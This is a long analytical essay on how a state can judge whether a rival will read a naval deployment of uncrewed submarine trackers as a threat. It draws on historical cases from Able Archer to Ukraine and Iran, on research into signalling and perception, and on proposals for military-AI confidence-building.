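The analysts said they did not know enough about the Soviet leadership's state of mind, how political differences influenced its decisions, or how it interpreted American exercises. Those unknowns made up almost the whole question, yet the analysts declared themselves confident "notwithstanding these uncertainties".

In March 1984, Meyer (1984) passed on a general's suggestion in *Memorandum From the Vice Chairman of the National Intelligence Council (Meyer)* that the agencies reconsider whether the Soviet response was what they would expect from a state anticipating a first strike. This is a better question than whether the response looked alarming. The partial alert was reassuring if a frightened Soviet Union would have alerted all its forces. But if it would have prepared quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared, analysts should have expected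 a partial alert.

British officials worried more. Sir Robert Armstrong's 1984 draft minute for the Prime Minister, in *Soviet Union* (released in 2013), described Soviet concern that NATO might launch a surprise attack under cover of an exercise. The Foreign Office tried to convince Washington of this concern, but some officials there suspected it of looking for an excuse to soften President Reagan's rhetoric and delay the new missiles.

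In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed with the 1984 analysts in *The Soviet "War Scare"*. After reading hundreds of documents and holding more than 75 interviews, it believed that Soviet leaders had really feared an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise. Some of its criticisms were of plain errors of inference. The analysts had assumed that units they had no information about were not on alert. They had also failed to mention that the United States had not seen a force-wide Soviet alert since the Second World War, so they could infer little from the absence of one.

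In a June 1984 memorandum to Reagan, CIA director William Casey had already given another reason to take the fear seriously. The Soviet Union had stopped lending soldiers for the harvest, delayed troop rotations and switched tractor factories to making tanks. Casey thought these steps made the expressions of concern more believable, since propaganda alone would have been cheaper. That is a fair use of the idea of a costly signal, but it does not settle what the fear was about. A government worried about the military balance in ten years' time might take the same steps as one expecting an attack next month. The 1984 estimate accepted that Soviet leaders were worried about the long-term balance but denied that they expected an imminent attack.

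The board admitted that some of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984, including reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who had spied for Britain and then defected. Some historians still reject its conclusion. Simon Miles, who has worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, argues that there was no war scare of the kind the board described and that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war. The two sides may partly be talking about different things, because Soviet leaders could have feared an American first strike in general without believing that this exercise was the start of one. The evidence for the general fear is better, and how Moscow saw the exercise is unresolved.

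If Miles is right, the 1984 analysts were roughly correct about Able Archer, but they were still too sure, given what they said they did not know. The board called its criticism largely procedural. It wanted analysts to set out each main interpretation, its probability, and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 10% chance the fear was real, and that wrongly dismissing a real fear would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly believing in a false one. The expected harm would be 0.10 × 20 = 2 from dismissing the fear and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 from believing in it. With these numbers, Washington should have acted as if the fear might be real, while still thinking it probably was not.

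The military officers in charge of Able Archer did something like this by chance. When parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, the officers decided on instinct to take no action, and the board thought they were right. The officer controlling A's vessels could face a similar decision. That officer needs to know beforehand whether to follow B's submarines if they suddenly leave port, since following them could look like the attack that B fears.

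### Arms for Ukraine and the attack on Russia's bombers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments repeatedly delayed sending Ukraine weapons because they feared Moscow's reaction. They usually feared that Russia would attack a NATO member or use a nuclear weapon, but it did neither after the weapons were delivered.

In an early example, Poland offered in March 2022 to hand its MiG-29 fighters to the United States for transfer to Ukraine. The Pentagon turned the offer down, and its spokesman, John Kirby, said that American intelligence thought the transfer could bring a significant Russian reaction and make military escalation with NATO more likely. Poland and Slovakia gave Ukraine MiG-29s about a year later, and Russia attacked neither country. This does not quite show that the forecast was wrong, because nobody tried the original plan. It would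 have moved the aircraft through an American base in the first weeks of the war, when Moscow had much less experience of Western aid.

Germany held off on sending Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine until January 2023, while Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned of a war between Russia and NATO. After the tanks arrived, Russia kept fighting in Ukraine much as before, and the war did not spread to NATO.

Long-range missiles drew a clearer response. In 2022 the United States refused to send Ukraine ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Washington wanted to avoid heading towards a third world war. The United States supplied a shorter-range version in 2023 and in November 2024 let Ukraine fire the missiles into Russia. Moscow then published looser conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new intermediate-range missile at the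 Ukrainian city of Dnipro, which Vladimir Putin called a response to the strikes. Officials who had predicted some retaliation were right, but the open retaliation stayed inside Ukraine. Western governments have also blamed Russia for sabotage in Europe, including parcels that caught fire in 2024, so counting only open attacks would understate the reaction.

The warnings were weaker on what Russia would do about the deliveries than on how it would see them. Russian leaders called the deliveries hostile and probably meant it. But they had strong reasons not to fight NATO while their army was tied down in Ukraine, and Western officials may have given those reasons too little weight.

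Supporters of caution reply that Russia's reactions were mild partly because the West was careful. Governments sent each type of weapon late and in small numbers, often with limits on where Ukraine could fire it, so Moscow had time to get used to each step before the next. If the supporters are right, the record is evidence of how Russia reacts to gradual aid, and it doesn't establish what would have happened if everything had arrived in March 2022. Critics answer that the delays gave Russia time to adapt its defences, which is a drawback whether or not the caution prevented anything. Neither side can show what faster aid would have led to, but the reply limits what A can infer from the war. If A relies on Russia's restraint as a precedent, it should probably send 5 vessels first rather than 40.

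In a sudden attack on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in lorries to strike bombers at several air bases, including aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy, warned that the risk had risen sharply, because an attack on a state's nuclear forces makes its response hard to predict. Trump said Putin had told him by telephone that Russia would have to respond. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but within days it launched very large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, and its defence ministry described one of the attacks as retaliation.

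This bears on the strait because the target was part of a nuclear force. It suggests that a state can lose some nuclear-capable aircraft without a nuclear response. But Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities and would surely have continued, so it is hard to say how much of June's bombing was a reaction. Russia's missile submarines and land-based missiles were also untouched, so there was never much doubt that it could retaliate. B may have far less in reserve. The absence of a nuclear response also doesn't refute Kellogg, who said only that the risk had risen.

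### Iran, 2020 to 2026

On 3 January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general, in Baghdad. Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, said the United States could be on the brink of a major conflict across the Middle East. Five days later, after giving the Iraqi government some warning, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. No American died, though more than 100 suffered brain injuries, and both governments then de-escalated. A few hours after the missile attack, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner by mistake and killed all 176 people on board.

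On 22 June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Commentators had warned that Iran might attack the roughly 40,000 American troops in the region and try to close the Strait of Hormuz. The next day, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving notice, as it had before an earlier attack. A ceasefire followed almost immediately.

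The war that began on 28 February 2026 went on for at least six months, although the two earlier episodes had made it natural to expect Iran to answer an American attack with one limited strike, clearly signalled in advance.

Iran's two earlier mild reactions could easily have occurred even if the danger of a severe one was substantial. If the true chance of a severe reaction was 30% each time, Iran would have reacted mildly twice in a row with probability 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%. A forecaster who took the two reactions as proof of a settled Iranian policy was therefore reading too much into them. Showing that the earlier restraint misled forecasters would take forecasts made before 28 February that relied on it. The length of the war alone is not enough to establish what Iran's leaders intended on the first day.

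The precedents were also less mild than the label suggests. In June 2025 Iran responded lightly to the United States but fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, so its reaction was limited only if one leaves Israel out. In 2020 some of the restraint was luck, since missiles that injured 100 people could easily have killed a few. Both American attacks were also short, so Iran's leaders could respond once and stop. They had less reason to hold back in any war that they thought threatened their own survival. A's analysts should likewise ask whether B accepted any earlier move in the strait only because it was soon over.

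### How often estimates fail

The estimates on Korea and Cuba are famous because they were wrong and the consequences were enormous. Historians rarely write about correct forecasts of routine reactions, such as a protest. Kent claimed that formal estimates had correctly predicted the other side's behaviour in hundreds of cases. He put output at 50 to 80 national estimates a year, or 500 to 800 in a decade, so the overall record could be very good despite a handful of disasters. But he did not count the misses, and many of the successes may have been easy, since anyone who forecasts that a cautious government will stay cautious will usually be right.

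Selection also hides false alarms, because when a government drops a move in response to an estimate, nobody learns whether the estimate was right. The warnings about Ukraine can be checked mainly because governments eventually went ahead. Researchers can't tell from the archive whether an estimate that stopped a move prevented a needless war or a harmless deployment.

This also limits what we can learn about causes from the failures. Kent's analysts relied on past Soviet caution and were wrong, but analysts who relied on it in other years were probably often right. Finding out whether relying on precedent makes estimates worse would require comparing how often analysts did it in the failures and in the successes. A's analysts can still use the cases to identify particular mistakes to look for, such as an outcome missing from the list or an untested belief about what B expects of A. But the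 cases give no reason to move the 9.5% up or down. That would require a sample of estimates chosen without regard to how they turned out.

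## How a rival decides what a move means

Nearly two thirds of the 9.5% comes from cases in which B believes the vessels are the start of an attack. To judge how likely that is, A's analysts need some idea of how B would come to believe it.

B first has to notice the move. Its radar operators will probably count the vessels within hours, and its officers will read any announcement A makes, but they won't hear what A's ministers said in cabinet. B's officials then ask what kind of opponent would send 40 submarine trackers to this place, and they revise their opinion of A accordingly.

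### What a peaceful A would have done

Suppose B's planners start out 20% sure that A is aggressive, meaning that it wants to be able to destroy B's missile submarines. Otherwise they think A is defensive and only wants to keep its place in the strait. They expect an aggressive A to send the vessels with a probability of 90%, and a defensive A with a probability of 60%. Once the vessels arrive, the chance that A is aggressive is:

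(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

B's planners raise their estimate only from 20% to 27%, because either kind of A would probably have sent the vessels. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often evidence appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Here it is only 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5.

The 60% is B's estimate, and A's ministers could easily misjudge it. They may think that any state in their position would do the same. If B's planners think there is only a 10% chance that a defensive state would put submarine trackers beside a nuclear base, the same 40 vessels raise their suspicion of A from 20% to 69%. Their suspicion would also reach 69% if the ratio stayed at 1.5 but they had started at 60%. A's analysts therefore need to know what B thought of A before the move, and how B expects a peaceful A to behave.

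Officials in a group may not revise their opinions this neatly. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment in which people judged an adversary's resolve either alone or in small groups. The groups rated the adversary as more resolved at the start and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If B's leaders behave like those groups, an explanation will help less if it reaches them a week after the vessels than if it reaches them before.

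The advisers who take part in a decision also matter. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawkish advisers dominated the discussion, even after allowing for how hawkish the president was.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

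A's ministers also want B to believe that A will stand firm, but a state that would give way has every reason to claim that it will too.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make a claim about their interests believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging things so that they will be punished only if they back down, usually by voters or political rivals at home.

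Suppose that B accepting A's presence in the strait is worth 100 to A if A is firm, but only 20 if A is bluffing and would leave if B pushed back. If sending the fleet costs 10, A might send it in either case, so B learns nothing about whether A is bluffing. If it costs 50, A would send it only if it were firm.

Now suppose sending the fleet is free, but A's prime minister promises on television to answer any attack on it. Backing down after that would cost 50. If B challenges the fleet 40% of the time, a bluffing A can expect:

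0.60 × 20 − 0.40 × 50 = −8

It does better to keep quiet. A firm A loses nothing by making the promise, since it would have answered an attack anyway.

In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a higher risk of war because a leader can't easily withdraw the promise. Fearon recognised that some leaders do bluff in practice.

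Sending the 40 vessels is a weak sunk-cost signal. A has probably bought them already and can bring them home, so it pays only for fuel, maintenance and some wear, and B should learn little about A's resolve. B should learn more from the televised promise, which should also make B less likely to fire on a vessel. But if B fired anyway, A's prime minister would be under pressure to retaliate over an uncrewed vessel, and an attack on crewed forces would become more likely.

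Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types. Installment costs fall due over time, like the rent on a base. A state pays reducible costs now but can partly recover them later if it does what it signalled. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when they were low. A repair yard on A's side of the strait might be a reducible cost. It is useful if A stays and a waste of money if A leaves, so building one could be better evidence of A's plans than sending another ten vessels.

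### When firmness deters and when it provokes

B may not hold back even if it becomes convinced of A's resolve. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, contrasts two accounts of how states come to fight.

In the deterrence model, a rival is looking for weakness. It treats each concession as a sign that more will follow, and only firmness stops it. The standard example is the British and French attempt to satisfy Hitler in 1938. In the spiral model, the rival arms because it is afraid, and firmness confirms its fear. Each side knows its own intentions are peaceful, assumes the other side knows this too, and so takes the other's preparations as proof of aggression. People often describe Europe before 1914 this way. Jervis thought each model fit some real conflicts. But a policy suited to one kind of conflict makes the other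 kind worse, and a frightened rival can look much like an ambitious one, which made Khrushchev's motives hard to judge in 1962.

B has been pressing its claim to the strait, which fits either account. If B is testing A, the vessels should make a clash less likely. If B is afraid for its submarines, they should make one much more likely. These invented figures agree with the earlier ones:

| If B is | Chance of a clash without the vessels | Chance of a clash with the vessels |
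|---|---|---|
| Testing A for weakness | 8% | 4% |
| Afraid for its submarines | 2% | 24% |

If the two kinds of B are equally likely, the average risk is 5% without the vessels and 14% with them, a rise of 9 points, as before. But the vessels raise the risk by 22 points if B is afraid and lower it by 4 if it is not. If the ministers put the harm from a clash at 5 units, as they originally did, the rise reaches their limit of 20 points only when the analysts are about 92% sure that B is afraid. If they put the harm at 50, the limit is 2 points, and a 23% chance that B is afraid is enough to stop the plan. So if ministers worry about nuclear war, finding out which kind of B they face is probably worth more than further work on the vessels' design.

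People in a hurry may lean towards the deterrence model without noticing. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer used an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. All four supported the idea that intuitive thinking favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thinking tends towards diplomacy. A's ministers could therefore approve the vessels too quickly, and B's could fire on them too quickly.

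Being strong doesn't necessarily make B feel less threatened either. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments and an analysis of American Cold War documents in which a sense of power was associated with perceiving more threat. In the American experiments, people who thought about rising power perceived more threat than people who thought about declining power. If this holds for B's leaders, a larger navy may not make them calmer about A's vessels.

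### What experiments have found

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo tested how people judge whether a country will stand firm. In a conjoint experiment, they described imaginary countries by several features, varied the features at random, and measured how much each one changed people's answers. Ordinary citizens relied heavily on a country's capabilities, its stakes, the signals it sent and its past actions. They also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, contrary to the theory that elected leaders make more credible threats because voters can punish them. A group of elite decision-makers agreed with the American public about democracies and interpreted costly signals in much the same way.

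This suggests that B will judge the vessels along with much else it knows about A. If A gave way in the last two disputes and little of its trade passes through the strait, the 40 uncrewed boats may not outweigh that. If A is a democracy, it may also have to do more than an autocracy would to convince B.

A common remedy for misreading a rival is to imagine how things look from its side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, with matched survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Prompting people to take the other side's perspective often led them to favour escalation instead of cooperation, which makes sense if they concluded that the other side was hostile.

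The evidence is mixed. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports an American experiment in which a similar prompt raised support for a treaty among political centrists. The effect may depend on what people already believe about the rival and which policy they are considering. Abbe (2026), which compares American and Chinese patterns of judgement, also cautions that using perspective-taking to correct misperception carries risks. The exercise may still be useful to A's analysts, whose job is to predict B's behaviour rather than to view B more favourably. But they shouldn't assume that B's leaders will calm down if asked to consider A's point of view.

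These studies measure what people say in surveys, whereas B's president will be deciding with real submarines at risk. Still, leaders seem to differ from the public less than critics of such research suppose. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and the public received the same treatment. He concluded that political scientists overstate the gaps between the two groups. Many differences in attitudes came from the makeup of the elite, such as its mix of ages and education, rather than from expertise in the subject.

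*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) surveyed members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Both of Fearon's signals made the politicians think a state was more resolved. But the politicians varied a lot in how credible they found the signals, and this depended more on their general views of foreign policy than on their military or political experience. An average over many respondents is therefore a fair guide to the direction of a signal's effect, but it predicts poorly how large the effect will be on a particular president.

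Israeli legislators and American voters also differ from the inner circle of an autocracy. If B is an autocracy, its leaders may have little sense of how A's voters would punish a broken promise. Even officials in a democracy misjudge their own public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) used seven paired surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites thought the public more isolationist than it was. If B's officials make the same mistake about A's public, they will give less weight to the prime minister's promise.

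### What AI changes

Stationing soldiers somewhere is convincing largely because it puts their lives at risk. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, recalls the political scientist Glenn Snyder's comparison of such troops to a plate-glass window that an aggressor has to break. The United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 for this reason. A can lose uncrewed vessels without losing lives, and if B thinks this made them easy to send, it will learn less from seeing them in the strait.

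A could try to make up for this by giving the software authority to fire. Sacks suggests that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation can show determination, because humans no longer make the decision. This ties a leader's hands without relying on voters.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea for nuclear threats in *Out of the Loop Again*, using survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia. A nuclear threat that an automated launch system would carry out could seem more credible than one that left the decision to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down. The study was later published in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Schwartz and Horowitz study the danger of such systems and don't recommend them. In War on the Rocks, they point out that an invader could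 use one to keep NATO from helping the invaded country.

The result probably applies only partly to the strait. A nuclear launch system threatens catastrophe, so even a small rise in the chance that the threat is real can frighten people, whereas an armed boat threatens much less. A would also have to convince B that the software, and not an officer on shore, had the final say, and B can't observe a software setting. B could reasonably doubt the claim, because leaders generally want to avoid commitments that would take escalation out of their control, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

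Sacks considers a naval blockade by autonomous weapons that are meant to fire on any ship crossing a set line. If the weapons are reliable and the approaching side knows it, the line works as a tripwire, which he considers the most stable case. If the approaching side believes the weapons are reliable but they aren't, the defender is bluffing, perhaps unintentionally. If the weapons are reliable but the warning hasn't reached the approaching side, that side has to guess. If the weapons are unreliable and the warning hasn't got through either, neither side knows what will happen. A currently plans to use unarmed vessels. Arming them would put A in one of these four positions, and B might not agree on which one.

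Hidden software also makes it harder to reassure B. Jervis, whose argument Sacks uses, thought the security dilemma was much milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. He called a world "doubly dangerous" if the two kinds of weapons look alike and attacking first has the advantage. B can't tell what A's trackers are for by looking at them, so even a defensive A has trouble buying equipment that an aggressive A would not want.

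B's fear may also depend more on general opinion of AI than on A's actual results. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early "hype periods," when people overestimate how well a technology works, and later "trust gaps," when they underestimate it. During a hype period, B could overrate the trackers, and A's own admirals could rely on them too much.

An accident could also lead B to open fire. Forty vessels running for 90 days add up to 3,600 days of operation. If each vessel has a serious navigation fault once in 5,000 days on average, the chance of at least one fault during the deployment is 51%. If B would answer such a fault with gunfire one time in twenty, accidents alone would account for about 2.6 of the 9.5 points.

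B will recognise some faults more easily than others. Sacks mentions chatbots that the Chinese Communist Party set up in 2017 to spread its message, but which called the party corrupt and incompetent. Nobody thought the party had ordered that. A sudden turn towards B's submarine base is harder to dismiss as a fault, because a hostile A might well order one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) adds that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and even respond automatically. It notes that shipboard defence systems, unlike nuclear command systems, don't require a human decision. B's systems might therefore respond before anyone in its government has judged whether the incident was an attack.

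### How A can change the way B takes the move

A's best chance of reassuring B is to do something that an aggressive A would find costly. Suppose A keeps the vessels at least 50 kilometres from the base. B's planners think a defensive A would accept that limit half the time, but an aggressive A, which needs to follow submarines as they leave port, only one time in five. Starting again from 20%, they would put the chance that A is aggressive at:

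(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.04 / 0.44 ≈ 0.09

The same 40 vessels now make B less suspicious than it was before they arrived. B can check the limit with its own radar, which it can't do with a promise about software. The limit also makes tracking harder for A, since trackers that stay away from the base may miss the submarines A has good reason to watch. If the trackers could follow B's submarines just as well from 60 kilometres, B would learn nothing from the limit.

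Prior notice works similarly, because a state planning a surprise attack would rather not announce it. The notice should say how many vessels are coming, where they will go and when they will leave. But notice also gives B time to block the strait, and a public announcement may oblige B's leaders to object loudly in front of their own people. Telling B privately a few days before the public announcement avoids some of that pressure.

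Visible human control can help B tell an accident from an attack. A could keep a crewed command ship within sight of the uncrewed vessels and have them stop if they lose contact with it. B's officers could then radio the crew, and a vessel that stopped would look less like an attacker than one that kept going. Putting a crew at risk might also make A look more resolved. But it would give B a crewed target, and the ministers put the harm from an attack on a crewed ship at 11 units, compared with 2 for an uncrewed one.

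An incidents agreement would settle in advance what some moves mean. CNAS (2021) cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 as a case of the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating to avoid miscalculation. The agreement barred the two navies from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and required them to give notice of actions that endangered navigation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on that model, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. CNAS (2024) proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to keep incidents from worsening tensions between the United States and China. It suggests that norms may be easier to adopt between two countries, though a group of like-minded states could also set an example for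 others.

The old rules don't transfer directly. Everyone can see a gun turn towards a ship, but an unarmed tracker has no obvious equivalent. B might see the equivalent as following a missile submarine for more than an hour. A and B would have to agree on that, and A may not want to if it bought the vessels to follow submarines.

A hotline is meant for use after prevention has failed. In the CSIS wargames, players who didn't know their rival's AI capabilities used diplomatic contact more to manage the uncertainty. They wanted each side to understand the other's systems better, and they also wanted extra surveillance. If the rival answers, a call is less likely to alarm it than more surveillance would be.

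### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have made some progress towards such a channel for AI, starting with unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since October 2019. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, members of both delegations suggest what their governments could do. Xiao, a Tsinghua scholar, wants the two countries to stop treating AI as a zero-sum or existential struggle. She accepts that some competition is unavoidable but thinks transparency and predictability could keep it manageable and leave room for selective cooperation. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, also written by Americans and Chinese, with one author from each country, discusses acceptable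 uses of AI in national security.

It would be hard to tell whether a government had adopted Xiao's proposal, because a state can talk about managed competition and still prepare for a struggle. By the reasoning above, B should learn more from a distance limit it can measure. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports a more specific idea from Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define, and wished that Washington and Beijing would take up the idea.

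The American and Chinese governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The incident channel followed in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that meeting. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". The lines she quotes from the Chinese account are more general and mention continuing to discuss AI's risks and benefits, preventing its misuse and keeping it under human control.

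As of 6 November 2026, Lonergan still described the dialogue and the channel as proposals. Neither includes a means of enforcement or verification, and she treats them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other) rather than arms control. This aim is modest but reasonable, since both governments say they worry about miscalculation. The term "SI incident" is unclear. It suggests a very capable system out of control, so officials might not apply it when a submarine tracker running ordinary software rams a patrol boat.

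The larger doubt is whether the rival would answer a call at all. For hours after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, senior Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained that no one answered when Washington used the hotline. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

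Chinese officials may have reasons other than hostility for leaving a hotline unanswered. Some suspect that a dependable hotline would encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer, because the Americans would count on talking their way out of trouble. Officials may also need the top leadership to decide what happened before anybody can speak for the country. If so, a channel will work worst in the first hours, when A most needs it. A would also learn little about B's intentions from silence, since B might stay silent whether it was preparing to shoot or still looking for someone with the authority to answer.

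Even a state that answers a call may not believe what it hears, as the United States did not believe Zhou Enlai's warnings in 1950. In the strait, if B answered half the time and every answered call settled the matter, the channel would remove about 1.3 of the 2.6 points that come from accidents. That reduction hardly matters if the limit is 20 points, but it could decide the question if the limit is 2. A can improve the odds by letting its operators speak directly to B's patrol boats on ordinary marine radio, since the captain of a damaged boat can listen without his president's permission.

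## Collecting evidence about the rival and about the deployment

The ministers' decision depends heavily on whether B is afraid for its submarines or testing A's resolve, and so far A's analysts have only guessed. Evidence helps them tell the two apart if they think it is more likely to appear in one case than in the other. B will denounce the vessels in either case, so a denunciation helps little, though it is the easiest evidence to collect.

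### Evidence about B

The table lists the evidence A should look for in the strait, most useful first. The order is a judgement and would change for a cyber operation or a missile-warning system.

| Evidence | Raises the estimate that B will use force | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether B can detect and identify the vessels | B sees craft near its base but can't tell what they are | B can confirm that they are unarmed and keep their distance |
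| What B believes they threaten | B has paid to hide or move its submarines since A first tested the trackers | B has enough missiles on land to retaliate without its submarines |
| Who decides, and what they are told | A commander at the base can open fire and writes the only report the president sees | The president must approve, and hears from diplomats too |
| Doctrine and rules for using force | Standing orders treat unidentified craft near the base as hostile | Patrols must hail and warn first, and have done so before |
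| Private messages | B names a limit that A's plan would cross | B proposes a way to handle incidents, then follows it |
| Preparations | Patrol boats load live ammunition outside the normal exercise season | Leave and exercises go ahead as scheduled |
| Public statements | Officials use words that came before force in earlier disputes | Officials call it a matter for the coast guard |

Detection is at the top because B can react only to what it notices. A can learn about B's sensors from B's purchases, its exercises and how it tracked earlier craft, but B has reason to hide how well the sensors work, and sometimes to exaggerate. Analysts can also mistake detection for identification. B may see the 40 hulls but take them for survey boats until someone leaks a description of the software. Its reaction would then come weeks late and could be angrier, because A would seem to have hidden their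 purpose.

A's engineers are a poor source on what B thinks the software can do. B's staff-college journals and its past complaints about tracking are better, and its spending is better still. B can say it fears for its deterrent even if it doesn't, but it is unlikely to build a second submarine base to support a false claim. Analysts should still check when B planned the base, since the reasons for building it may be unrelated to A.

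Analysts can use past incidents, memoirs, defectors and sometimes intercepted messages to work out who decides for a rival state. In 1950, American analysts wrongly assumed that Moscow would decide for Beijing. A leader can also mislead on purpose, for instance by blaming hardliners at home to win a concession. Software may soon make it harder to tell who decides. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects the risk of escalation to rise if China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) adopts AI-enabled command, because outsiders would not understand how it forms decisions or what data it uses.

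A can learn from manuals, laws and leaked orders what B's officers are permitted to do, but the record of what B's patrols did under the same rules is better evidence of how they will act. Governments publish some doctrine to frighten foreign readers, and an officer with permission to fire may choose not to.

Private messages have a mixed record, and Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) describes one assurance that was kept and one that was broken. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz trusted him, and the withdrawal began the next spring. In September 1938 Hitler assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that he would not occupy the rest of Czechoslovakia if he got the Sudeten territories. Chamberlain trusted him too,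 and Germany invaded six months later. Either promise could have been made by someone who didn't intend to keep it, so A should give more weight to a message that commits B to something A can soon check.

Satellites, ship-tracking data and radio traffic can reveal the rival's preparations. Their main weakness is that most preparations will start only after the vessels have sailed. Analysts also need to know what the rival's normal activity looks like. In 1979, reports that the Soviet Union had placed a combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington. The panic subsided when officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962.

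Changes of wording in B's public statements usually mean more than harsh wording does, so A needs a record of what B said before earlier clashes and before disputes that did not lead to one.

### Leaders and intelligence services look at different things

Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which of these indicators American and British officials used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Some theories predict that observers will look at an adversary's military strength, and others predict that they will look at its costly actions. Her own "selective attention thesis" is that leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the adversary's arsenal. Her three cases fit this thesis better than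 they fit either alternative.

In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, gave President Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. It left out the Soviet arsenal. Brzezinski soon concluded that Soviet intervention in Africa was part of a larger design, whereas Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw only opportunism. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June. Vance considered it an aberration. The intelligence agencies also disagreed, but they argued mostly from the balance of forces, and those that thought the Soviet Union stronger also expected it to be more aggressive.

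President Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. By mid-1988 both Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, thought Soviet intentions had changed, partly because Gorbachev had taken actions that required sacrifices. The intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates until mid-1989. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who had been more hawkish from the start and spent less time with Soviet leaders, never changed his mind.

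Like Reagan, Chamberlain relied on personal impressions. After meeting Hitler, he wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon". The British Chiefs of Staff studied German rearmament instead, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. War came in September 1939, so studying armaments was not a safe alternative to relying on personal impressions.

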